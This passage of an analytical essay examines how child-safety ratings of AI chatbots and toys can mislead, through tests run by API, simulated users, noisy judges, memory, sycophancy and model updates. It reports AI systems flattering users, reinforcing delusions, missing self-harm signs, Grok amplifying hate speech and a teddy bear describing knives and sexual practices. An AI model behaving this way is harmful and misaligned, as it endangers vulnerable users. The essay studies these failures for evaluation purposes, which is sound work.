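Testing the app itself is slow, which makes it tempting to test only the underlying model. At the pace of the therapy-app assessment, which took 15 weeks, 30,000 exchanges would take nearly three years. A program can send that many prompts far more quickly through an API, a connection that lets software use the model without opening the app. But Robbie Torney, who leads the institute's assessments, explains in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that testing through an API often leaves out the system prompt, safety filters, memory, crisis procedures and parental controls. The result can be a score for "a version of the product no teen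 has ever used".

Wang and colleagues sent the same questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, both through the companies' apps and through the closest matching API. The API scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average. One test of flattery measures whether an assistant takes a storyteller's side even when the story's morals are reversed. On that test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API.

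The gap between app and API results can also change which product looks better. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant through the API but lost to it in the app. In the systems where the researchers could try it, adding system prompts that people had circulated online reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Neither the researchers nor an outside rater could confirm that the app and the API ran exactly the same model, so some of the gap may come from a difference between models.

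Benchmark questions are very different from a conversation with a distressed user. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, came closer with 56 conversations of 20 turns each, about subjects such as conspiracies, mania and pseudoscience. Another model played the user, and research assistants copied its messages by hand into the ChatGPT app. An older model, ChatGPT-4o, behaved almost twice as badly through the API as in the app, on a measure of how often and how strongly it did things like reinforce delusions. ChatGPT-4o also referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app. ChatGPT-5 behaved worse in the app than through the API, but the gap was smaller.

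A rater therefore can't correct API results by subtracting a fixed amount. The direction of the error can depend on which behavior the rater counts. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, gave four assistants an account of a fight that had left the user injured, 30 times in each setting. Through the API, no assistant asked whether the user was safe. In the apps, the assistants asked in up to 28 of the 30 runs, depending on the assistant and on whether the user typed or spoke. For medical advice, the API results were too favorable. All four assistants told the user to seek care in every API run, but in only 10 to 25 of the 30 runs in the apps' voice modes.

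The study is weak evidence that the apps' extra layers caused the differences, because it used a single story and most of the companies offered different models through the API and in the app. But its comparison of typing and speaking is useful to raters. All four assistants always recommended medical care when the user typed, so a tester who never used voice mode would have missed the problem.

The institute's accounts avoid most of these errors, but a new account can also be unrealistic. ChatGPT for Teens can send parents an alert when a conversation suggests serious danger. The Common Sense Media testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert came. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Testers could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about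 whether the alerts work, depending on whether they used only new accounts or only old ones.

OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which relies on reporting by TechCrunch. If the alerts are meant to depend on an account's history, OpenAI has some grounds for saying this. But the objection is less convincing as a defense of that design, because a teenager may mention suicide on the first day of using an account.

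### How well testers stand in for teenagers

A test persona is useful only if the assistant treats it as it would treat a real user. Torney admits that a researcher with a test account "still isn't a teen living their life alongside the product". A model can play the user more cheaply, and researchers have begun to check these simulated users against real people.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports one of the larger comparisons of real and simulated users, in which 451 people worked through 165 tasks with an AI agent and 31 simulators then played the same role. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback. A safety test with such users would probably overstate the product's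 safety, because a real teenager in distress may be vague, change the subject or get annoyed.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favorable result from 909 conversations about math tutoring and document writing. When a simulator had a profile of a user's background and writing style, its ratings of assistants correlated with human ratings at about 0.7, which is good enough to sort strong tutors from weak ones. But a safety label depends on rare failures, and a simulator could rank assistants well without ever sending the message that triggers one. Neither study looked at teenagers in crisis, where checking a simulator against real users would raise ethical problems.

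Developers increasingly train their assistants on simulated users, which creates a further risk. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes assistants that were trained on one simulator and then tested with real people. Testing the assistants with simulators they had not trained on reproduced the gap that appeared with people. A rater who relies on simulation should therefore use several simulators, preferably ones that the developer did not train on.

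People who play teenagers avoid some of these faults, but they can still make the test too easy by being too clear. The 95 percent threshold applies to *clear* disclosures. The therapy apps' most consistent failure was with signs that were ambiguous one by one and alarming only when taken together. Suppose a product detects 98 percent of clear disclosures and 40 percent of indirect ones, and that 30 percent of real disclosures are clear. It then detects

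0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.4 ≈ 57 percent

of all disclosures, although it passes the threshold easily. The real proportions are unknown, but the calculation shows how little a high score on clear disclosures guarantees. The institute's test plan for the therapy apps did include gradual disclosures, and without them Wysa would have looked considerably safer.

### Who decides what counts as a failure

Each test ends with a person or a program judging the assistant's reply, which is easy when the question has a definite answer. Wang and colleagues checked 1,280 of their automatically graded answers by hand and agreed with the software on 98.7 percent. Judging whether a reply feeds a delusion is much harder. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, two research assistants graded every reply for eight behaviors, and the correlation between their grades was only 0.41. It rose to 0.52 when the researchers combined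 the behaviors into overall measures of good and bad conduct.

The study's main results stayed the same whichever grader the researchers used. This is plausible, because a comparison between two products can survive a lot of noise if the graders treat both alike. A fixed threshold has no such protection. Let *p* be the true miss rate, *s* the share of real misses that the judge notices, and *f* the share of good replies that the judge wrongly counts as misses. The miss rate in the results is then

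*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

If a product misses 8 percent of disclosures and a lenient judge notices only half of the misses, the measured miss rate is 4 percent, and the product passes the 95 percent threshold. Another product misses only 2 percent, but its strict judge notices 90 percent of the misses and wrongly faults 5 percent of the good replies. Its measured miss rate is 6.7 percent, so the safer product fails. Further tests with the same judges would not correct these results.

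A model judge makes grading more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. Each research assistant agreed more closely with GPT-5, which also graded the conversations, than with the other research assistant. But GPT-5 was grading replies from ChatGPT-5, and Torney warns that a judge may be "blind in exactly the places the system it's judging is blind". The institute's use of psychiatrists is sensible for clinical questions, although experts can disagree too. A rater could measure that disagreement by having two psychiatrists grade the same transcripts separately and publishing how often they agree.

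### The cost in time

According to Torney, a full assessment can take weeks, because people have to create the accounts, hold the conversations, review the replies and check the ratings against one another. Automated tests are faster but harder to validate or to run on the real product. The institute is working with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to find out which methods are reliable, and Common Sense Media plans to turn its experts' work into repeatable, automated tests. Common Sense Media would need to run the expert and automated tests on the same cases and check that they find the same failures before it could trust the automated ones.

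A rating can be out of date on the day it appears. The therapy-app tests ended on April 29, and Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) reported the results on May 18. By then, Earkick and Youper were no longer available. The company behind another app, Alongside, had told the researchers that the app now alerted schools immediately when a student showed signs of an eating disorder. The researchers had not confirmed the change, so the app's "Low" rating was based on tests of the earlier version.

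## How users change the behavior that was rated

Users can make a rating out of date, just as an update can. An assistant's replies depend on the whole conversation and on any saved memories, so even users with no wish to defeat the safeguards can unintentionally change its behavior by mentioning an illness, talking for hours, coming back the next day or disagreeing.

### What the user reveals

A tip about eating smaller portions is harmless for most adults but could be dangerous for a teenager with an eating disorder. A rater who sees only the tip can't tell which case it is.

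In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much the safety of a reply depends on the user. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, depending on things like debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another model then scored each reply for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the client in the profile.

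The same replies that scored 5 ("safe") for a generic user scored only 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients. For clients with low vulnerability, the score stayed at 5 or rose to 6. The generic score was therefore about right for clients with low vulnerability but too favorable for highly vulnerable ones.

The assistants hadn't seen the client profiles, so they could not adapt their answers. In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the client to the question, such as income or debt. The score for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, still about a point below the generic score. When regular users of assistants ranked the facts they would be most likely to mention, their top five nearly matched the five that professionals considered most important for safe advice, so users did not seem to be choosing the wrong facts to share.

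No expert checked the scores, so the two-point drop is a rough figure. The direction of the change is more reliable because it was the same for all three assistants and both subjects. A rater therefore has to judge each reply with a particular user in mind, and a transcript alone may not contain enough information to do that.

Knowing the user's age helps an assistant avoid some harms more than others. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, using scenarios written by clinicians. The conversations were run with and without a system prompt that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence. A model then graded the replies on whichever of 22 safety criteria applied.

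| Failures | Without the teen prompt | With the teen prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Not responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Not responding to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

The prompt combined the user's age with instructions, so the researchers can't say how much of the improvement came from stating the age alone. The conversations also went through APIs instead of the apps teenagers use. But the table shows that telling a model it is talking to a teenager may not help with the failures parents fear most.

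An assistant's safety behavior can also depend on whether a distressed user expresses delusional beliefs. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared matched conversations in which a user became increasingly distressed, with or without such beliefs. In the later, more serious part of the conversations, the small open model OLMo-3-7B had a safety-intervention rate of 37.2 percent without the delusions and 8.3 percent with them. Commercial models, by contrast, intervened earlier when the user was delusional. A rater therefore can't assume that a given disclosure will shift every assistant's safety in the same direction.

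### The November 2025 assessment

The therapy apps in Common Sense Media's 2026 tests often missed problems that a test persona revealed bit by bit. The organization had already found the same weakness in general assistants. For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), its researchers and psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on 13 mental health conditions that commonly affect teenagers.

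The testers used teen accounts for ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, with parental controls or supervision switched on for the first two. Claude had no teen protections to test, because Anthropic requires users to be over 18. The testers sent single messages that stated a problem outright, and held longer conversations in which symptoms emerged gradually, as psychiatrists know they do with real patients. For each conversation, they asked whether the user could be in danger and what reasonable steps would help prevent harm.

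All four assistants handled explicit statements about suicide and self-harm much better than their earlier versions had. They generally took the statement seriously, gave a crisis line and encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult. They did much worse when the warning signs were spread over a long exchange. The assessment's term for this failure is "missed breadcrumbs".

When a tester told ChatGPT outright that they had been cutting themselves, it referred them to two crisis services and urged them to tell an adult. In a longer conversation, a tester mentioned scratching as a way to cope and later asked for drugstore products to hide the scars from the swim team, and ChatGPT recommended products and gave a price.

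The other assistants had similar problems. A tester who had already shown symptoms of psychosis told Gemini about a homemade tool that predicted the future, and Gemini asked eagerly how it worked. Meta AI recognized vomiting after meals as a possible sign of disordered eating, but dropped the subject when the tester blamed an upset stomach. Claude did best, connecting an impulsive tattoo, trouble concentrating and a sudden plan to leave school, and it kept urging the tester to talk to someone even when they played down the problem. But it also tended to treat signs of an eating disorder as a digestive complaint before it recognized the pattern.

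Common Sense Media's "Unacceptable" risk rating covers one use of the four assistants, mental health support for teenagers, and not the products as a whole. Naming the use is more helpful than a bare "13+" because a parent can allow homework and rule out counseling. But all four assistants share a single rating, so a parent who reads only the headline won't learn that Meta AI performed worst and Claude best.

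Common Sense Media (2025) published the results on November 20 and asked companies to stop safeguards from weakening in long conversations. OpenAI had just tried to do this. In October it reported that its updated model was over 95 percent reliable even in longer and more challenging conversations, according to the news site The Decoder. The testers used ChatGPT after this update and found that it suggested talking to a trusted adult more often, but it was no better at noticing conditions other than explicit suicidal thoughts and self-harm.

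These results may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI chose its own test conversations, and the psychiatrists looked for a much wider range of conditions. The assessment includes examples and general findings but no failure rates, so nobody can calculate how much the results differ.

### Does length itself weaken safeguards?

Before the assessment, OpenAI had admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

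This is good evidence that the problem exists, since a company has little reason to invent such a weakness. But OpenAI didn't say how often it happens or how long a conversation has to be. We can't work out either from the November assessment, because its longer conversations were also vaguer. ChatGPT might have missed the scars because the conversation was long, or because the tester never used the word "cutting".

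In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of conversation length. They collected transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, linked to their use of chatbots. They gave a model part of one of these conversations, ending with a user message, and judged its reply. They then repeated the test with the same final message but more of the earlier conversation before it.

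When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 percent of the time with the shorter history and 41.1 percent of the time with 350 more messages. Part of this increase might come from the model imitating bad replies earlier in the transcript, so the researchers adjusted for how often those replies had shown the same behavior. After this adjustment, a further 100 messages still raised delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points and relationship behavior, such as expressing romantic feelings for the user, by about 6. They had no clear effect on flattery or on actively helping with harm.

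The history came from someone else's conversation with an older assistant, usually GPT-4o. A newer model might have steered the user elsewhere long before message 350. The researchers also selected conversations that had gone badly. The experiment therefore shows what models do once a long conversation has already gone badly, but gives little evidence of how often an ordinary one does.

Length may matter less in other settings. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tests models on yes-or-no questions and describes the evidence on length as scant and its effect on the truth of answers as unsettled. Work on mental health gives more reason for concern. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), researchers tested nine widely used chatbots on simulated users and found that risk typically built up over several turns, without any single catastrophic reply. How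 it built up depended on the user's vulnerability and what they wanted.

Telling the assistant more about the user doesn't necessarily stop its replies from getting worse during a conversation. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) found that stating a child's age improved the replies overall but made no significant difference to how fast their quality fell over repeated follow-up questions.

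A rater should test long conversations as well as short ones, and publish their lengths. Moore and colleagues limited their main test to stretches of up to 20 messages because longer ones cost much more to run and are hard to strip of personal details. A label based on 20-message conversations is still useful for people who ask a few questions and leave, but it is weaker evidence that the assistant can be trusted with someone who confides in it all evening.

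### Memory between sessions

Many assistants save short notes about a user after a conversation ends and add them to the prompts in later conversations. Two people can then ask the same question and get different answers because of what they told the assistant last month.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three commercial memory systems that developers can add to a model. For each of 598 questions about science, medicine and everyday morality, they simulated a short conversation in which a user expressed a plausible misconception. They then asked the model the question, giving it either the whole conversation or only the notes that a memory system had saved.

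The researchers looked at questions that a model answered correctly when it had no history at all, and counted how often it switched to the user's mistaken answer. For GPT-5.2, the results were:

| What the model received | Moral questions | Science and medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
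| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same problem as GPT-5.2. On moral questions, its rate rose from 1.6 percent with the whole conversation to 40.2 percent with Mem0.

According to the researchers, a few notes mislead a model more than the conversation they came from because the notes preserve what the user believed and leave out the assistant's correction. Their further tests support this explanation. With Mem0, the notes misled the model at almost the same rate whether the assistant in the original conversation had supported the user's mistake (43.7 percent) or criticized it (42.1 percent). The rate fell to 6.9 percent when the user accepted the criticism and said so, presumably because the notes then recorded the change of mind.

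Memory can also correct a model's mistakes. When the user had been right and the model wrong, the saved notes led the model to the right answer in 72 to 87 percent of moral questions. Memory seems to amplify whatever the user believed, so its effect on safety depends on the user. The exact figures may not apply to ChatGPT or Gemini, which have their own memory systems.

OpenAI has tried to use memory as a safeguard. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 percent in cases of harm to others. The company didn't publish the starting rates. A 50 percent improvement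 could mean going from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90 percent, and only the second would come close to the 95 percent that Common Sense Media requires for clear disclosures.

Both kinds of memory are another reason, besides the missing alerts in ChatGPT for Teens, for raters not to rely on new accounts. Testers should also vary the history of their older accounts, because an assistant may behave quite differently after a month of homework questions than after a month of conspiracy theories.

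### Agreement with the user

Models tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. This makes an assistant's behavior depend on users' opinions, including their opinions of themselves.

In a study by Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks to ask the questions they would normally ask an AI, about 90 each on average. The researchers then took ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, which had decided in each case that the person asking was in the wrong. They put each conflict to five models, ending with a question like "Was I wrong?", and counted the replies that suggested no wrongdoing.

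Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such a reply 30 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 gave one 36 percent of the time. Adding a memory profile that summarized one student's two weeks of use raised the rate by about 45 percentage points for Gemini and 33 for Claude. The full conversations raised it by only 12 points for Gemini and 2 for Claude. As with the memory systems, the summary had more effect than the original, although the researchers suspect that the profile's accompanying instruction to personalize was partly responsible.

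GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either kind of history, so sycophancy of this kind is not inevitable. The researchers also gave the models unrelated conversations of the same length, with no information about the student. This raised Gemini's rate by 9 points, which is some evidence that length alone has an effect.

Ordinary disagreement can also weaken an assistant's limits. To test this, Mock and colleagues ran each simulated conversation between a teenager and a chatbot until the chatbot refused a request or set a limit. They then copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. In one copy the teenager accepted the limit, and in another they pushed back with emotional pressure. Everything before that reply was identical, so the reply caused any systematic difference that followed.

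Without the teen prompt, the chatbots' failure rates on the criteria for mental health diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the user pushed back, and more than 80 percent of the chatbots got worse. In a similar comparison, more than 90 percent of the chatbots failed more often on emotional dependence when the user turned down a suggestion to seek outside help. A model played the teenager, and the clinicians who reviewed its messages rated them "very realistic" in only 7 of 12 assessments, so real teenagers may push back differently.

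Adults can have the same effect without any emotional pressure. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) reports that when users keep suggesting alternatives in health conversations, models hold less firmly to their initial position and become worse at recognizing the correct explanation when the user suggests it. It is normal for a worried patient to ask "but couldn't it be something else?" five times, but a test persona who accepts the first answer would miss this weakness.

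### What the opening reply predicts

There is evidence in favor of short tests, even though all this seems to count against them. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages drawn or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations. They checked whether the replies broke rules against behavior such as flattery, pretending to be human, or offering the assistant as a replacement for human relationships.

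They then gave 16 models real conversations of two to five turns and judged the reply to every user message. Fifteen of these models had taken both tests and ranked in a similar order on each, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean the same order). Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra had the lowest violation rates on both tests. A rater who only wants to know which assistants behave better could learn a lot from opening replies, with much less testing.

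A suitability label usually certifies that a product is good enough, and violation rates rose in longer conversations. Grok-4.7 broke the rules in 13.8 percent of checks on opening messages and 20.1 percent in the longer conversations. With a limit of 15 percent, it would have passed the short test and failed the long one. Some of the increase occurs because a model that gives several replies has more chances to break a rule.

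The ranking also didn't hold for some products. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth to 11th and Claude Opus 4.6 from sixth to 14th, mainly because they used flattery and artificially human speech far more often in the longer conversations. Even those conversations had only five turns, and the study doesn't show whether the ranking would hold over hundreds of messages or for suicide risk, which the rules don't directly cover. The best use of opening messages is probably to screen many products with little effort, so that testers can spend their time on long conversations with the ones that people use most or that look worst.

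### The user mix

A product's overall failure rate depends on the user mix, just as the frequency of violence did in the war-fiction example:

overall failure rate = sum over groups of (share of users × failure rate in the group).

Suppose an assistant fails in 0.01 percent of conversations with most users and 2 percent of conversations with a vulnerable group. If the vulnerable group is 2 percent of users, the overall rate is

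0.98 × 0.01% + 0.02 × 2% ≈ 0.05 percent.

If the group grows to 10 percent of users, the rate becomes

0.90 × 0.01% + 0.10 × 2% ≈ 0.21 percent.

The rate has roughly quadrupled even though the product hasn't changed. If the label guarantees a rate below 0.1 percent, it becomes false once the vulnerable group passes about 4.5 percent of users. This could happen simply because teenagers start recommending the assistant to friends who feel low.

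The formula assumes that everyone has the same number of conversations. If the vulnerable 2 percent have five times as many as other users, they account for about 9 percent of conversations, and the overall rate is already about 0.19 percent. People who rely on an assistant for comfort may well use it more, so a rater should weight each group by its number of conversations if possible, though usually only the company has those figures.

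A user can also move between groups. The lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that ChatGPT contributed to a teenager's suicide. Huang and colleagues recount that the boy first used it for homework and later began to confide in it. Even an accurate count of who signed up would not have shown this change in how he used it.

The label can change the mix of users. A lower age rating lets in younger users, and a reassuring label may encourage parents of troubled children to allow a product they would otherwise have avoided. A rater who estimates the mix before publishing the label may therefore describe a different population from the one that will rely on it.

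### Average or worst-served group

A rater could base the label on the overall rate or on the rate in the group that the product serves worst. In the example, the two give very different answers:

| Vulnerable group's share of users | Overall rate | Rate in the worst-served group | Failures in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.05% | 2% | About 5,000 |
| 10% | 0.21% | 2% | About 21,000 |

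The overall rate is the right figure for estimating total harm. A regulator deciding which of two products to investigate first would want to know that one causes 5,000 failures and the other 21,000, but would not learn this from the worst-group rate.

A parent needs to know the risk to one child. If that child is in the vulnerable group, the risk per conversation is 2 percent, 40 times the overall rate of 0.05 percent. The parent may not know which group the child is in, especially if the child has confided only in the chatbot. A worst-group label also stays accurate when the mix of users changes, as long as the failure rate within each group stays the same.

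Averaging over different harms has the same weakness, though Common Sense Media avoids doing this. A label based on Mock and colleagues' overall figure would have made the product look much safer with the teen prompt, even though failures on indirect signs of suicide risk did not change.

One serious objection to worst-group labels is that they can keep a useful product away from the 98 percent of users it serves well. In Kempermann and colleagues' study, clients with few problems got advice at least as safe as the generic score suggested, so a label based on the most vulnerable clients would have misled them.

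The result also depends on how the rater divides up the users. Dividing them more finely will usually turn up a worse group, but some of those groups will look bad only by chance. Suppose a product fails in exactly 1 percent of conversations for everyone, and a rater runs 100 tests on each of 30 groups. There is about a 43 percent chance that at least one group will show four or more failures, so the rater may well report a "worst group" with at least four times the true failure rate. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) warns that an average can hide a harmed subgroup, but that a badly designed subgroup analysis can produce unreliable findings.

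A rater can address the second objection by choosing a few groups before testing, where there is a specific reason to expect harm, and running enough tests on each. Teenagers with eating disorders or suicidal thoughts would be obvious choices.

The first objection depends on the label's wording. "Suitable for ages 13 and up" includes depressed 14-year-olds, and depressed teenagers are common enough that any popular assistant will have many of them as users. It is fairer to base a label with that wording on how well the assistant serves the worst-served of the named groups. A rater who wants to use the average should state on the label which users it excludes.

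## How updates and changed settings make a rating out of date

Companies also change the assistant itself, often while its name and age rating stay the same. Drift is any change in a product's behavior after it has been rated. *Child safety lab launching 'independent crash testing' for AI tools*, Duffy's CNN article on the launch of the Youth AI Safety Institute, notes that AI models often gain new capabilities every week or month, while a physical product may hardly change once it is on sale. The institute's tests of therapy apps took 15 weeks, long enough for an app with monthly updates to change three or four times.

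### What can change and who can see it

| What changes | Who controls it | What an outside rater can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers set by training) | The model's developer | A new model name, if there is one |
| System prompt | The operator | The text, if the operator publishes it |
| Filters | The operator, the model's supplier or both | Usually only which messages they block |
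| Memory | The operator designs it, and users supply the content | The feature, but often not exactly what the model receives |
| Connected tools, such as web search | The operator, and whoever runs the tool or writes the web pages | That the tool exists, but not every change in what it returns |
| Persona or extra training | A business that builds on the model, and sometimes the user | The persona's name and manner, but rarely its instructions |

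Developers sometimes change a model's weights without changing its name. In about a year, up to May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, all focused on personality and helpfulness.

Changes are even harder to see when one company builds on another's model. Alilo, a Chinese toymaker, advertises that its talking bunny uses OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. But OpenAI told Ars Technica that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API traffic from Alilo's domain (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). If the supplier can't readily confirm which model is in a toy, a rater has little chance of noticing when the toymaker replaces the model.

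### GPT-4o in April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. The new version was much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

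In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring replies. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

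Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

Staff watched early use and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday, April 27, they could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

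Within a week, the name "GPT-4o" had referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with revised instructions and the old model again. A rating based on tests from that Saturday would have been out of date by Tuesday. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Apple's questionnaire would not have revealed the change either, because it has no question about sycophancy.

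OpenAI's account doesn't give the rate of sycophantic replies before or after the update, so it can't show how large the shift was.

### Grok's instructions in July 2025

The chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X when users tag it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI updated code that handles posts before they reach the model. The update accidentally added old instructions to Grok's prompt. The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

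The web page *Groks instructies* reproduces the full statement in which xAI blames three of the added lines. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Grok then prioritized matching the conversation over its other rules and reinforced hate speech that users had already posted in the same thread. The model's weights had not changed, and xAI says no other service using its models was affected.

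xAI normally tests a new model by itself and then tests the finished bot, with its system prompt, on a range of personas like those found on X. The statement doesn't say whether the July 7 update went through any of this. xAI added new pre-release steps afterwards, which suggests that the existing ones had missed the fault or that nobody had applied them to this update.

Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8. They found the responsible lines by experimentally removing parts of the instructions, and disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m. They later checked the repair by simulating the posts and threads that had triggered the failure. A rater who ran one short test a week, at a random time, would have had less than a 10 percent chance of testing Grok while the fault was active.

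Publishing the system prompt would not necessarily have helped, because the instructions of July 7 came from old code and someone reading the official prompt could easily have missed them. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that, after an earlier unauthorized change to Grok's instructions, xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and to monitor Grok constantly.

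Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported on July 8 that xAI had also told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. xAI's statement doesn't mention this change, and outsiders have to rely on the company's own experiments to know which instructions did the harm.

A week later, xAI described how Grok 4's behavior could change without an update. When users asked the model for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". A rater who had asked the same question before the meme existed could have got a harmless answer from the same model with the same instructions. xAI changed the prompt again, and this time outsiders could read the new text on GitHub, as Willison (2025) noted in *15th July 2025*.

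### The Kumma teddy bear

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear with a chatbot inside, made by the Singapore company FoloToy. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a Kumma bought by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. The bear ran on GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose another model on a web page. The name "Kumma" therefore covered several products from the start, and a parent could switch between them without an update from the company.

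With GPT-4o, Kumma explained where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. With a model from the French company Mistral, it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. When asked about sex or drugs early in a conversation, the bear usually gave a little information and then changed the subject. But in conversations of ten minutes to an hour, again with GPT-4o, it explained sexual practices in detail and brought up some that the researchers had not mentioned.

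The researchers admit that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. FoloToy gave no age range for the bear and, unlike some competitors, did not advertise strong safeguards on its website. The published accounts of the case include no pre-release test results.

PIRG published its findings on November 13, 2025, and the fault then led to a quick change of model:

- OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models a day later, as Harding reports, and told reporters that the company had violated its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear.
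- By November 28 the bear was on sale again, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy's 'Kumma' AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025). FoloToy described its review as a "full week" of testing and improvements.
- The list of models on FoloToy's web page now included two versions of GPT-5.1, according to Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, who could not establish which model was the default.
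- On December 12, PIRG reported that Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks.

The improvement seems to have lasted. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, in PIRG's November 2026 tests. A warning label based on the 2025 tests would now overstate the bear's risks.

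It is hard to know what made Kumma safer. Landymore mostly credits the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, but FoloToy says it also strengthened its content moderation and added safety rules. If the new model made the difference, another change of model could undo the improvement, whereas separate filters might keep working. Pendley (2026) writes in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* that by 2026 it had become less clear which model the bear was using.

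A company's promise to fix a product is also weak evidence that the product has improved. After PIRG's tests in 2025, Alilo said it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed" review of its bunny. In 2026 the bunny gave sexually explicit answers again, and its safeguards still weakened as conversations went on. A rater who had removed a warning from both toys because of the companies' statements would have been wrong about the bunny, though right about the bear.

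### How much behavior shifts

These cases are memorable because something went badly wrong, so they are weak evidence of what an ordinary update does. Comparisons of successive versions have more mixed results.

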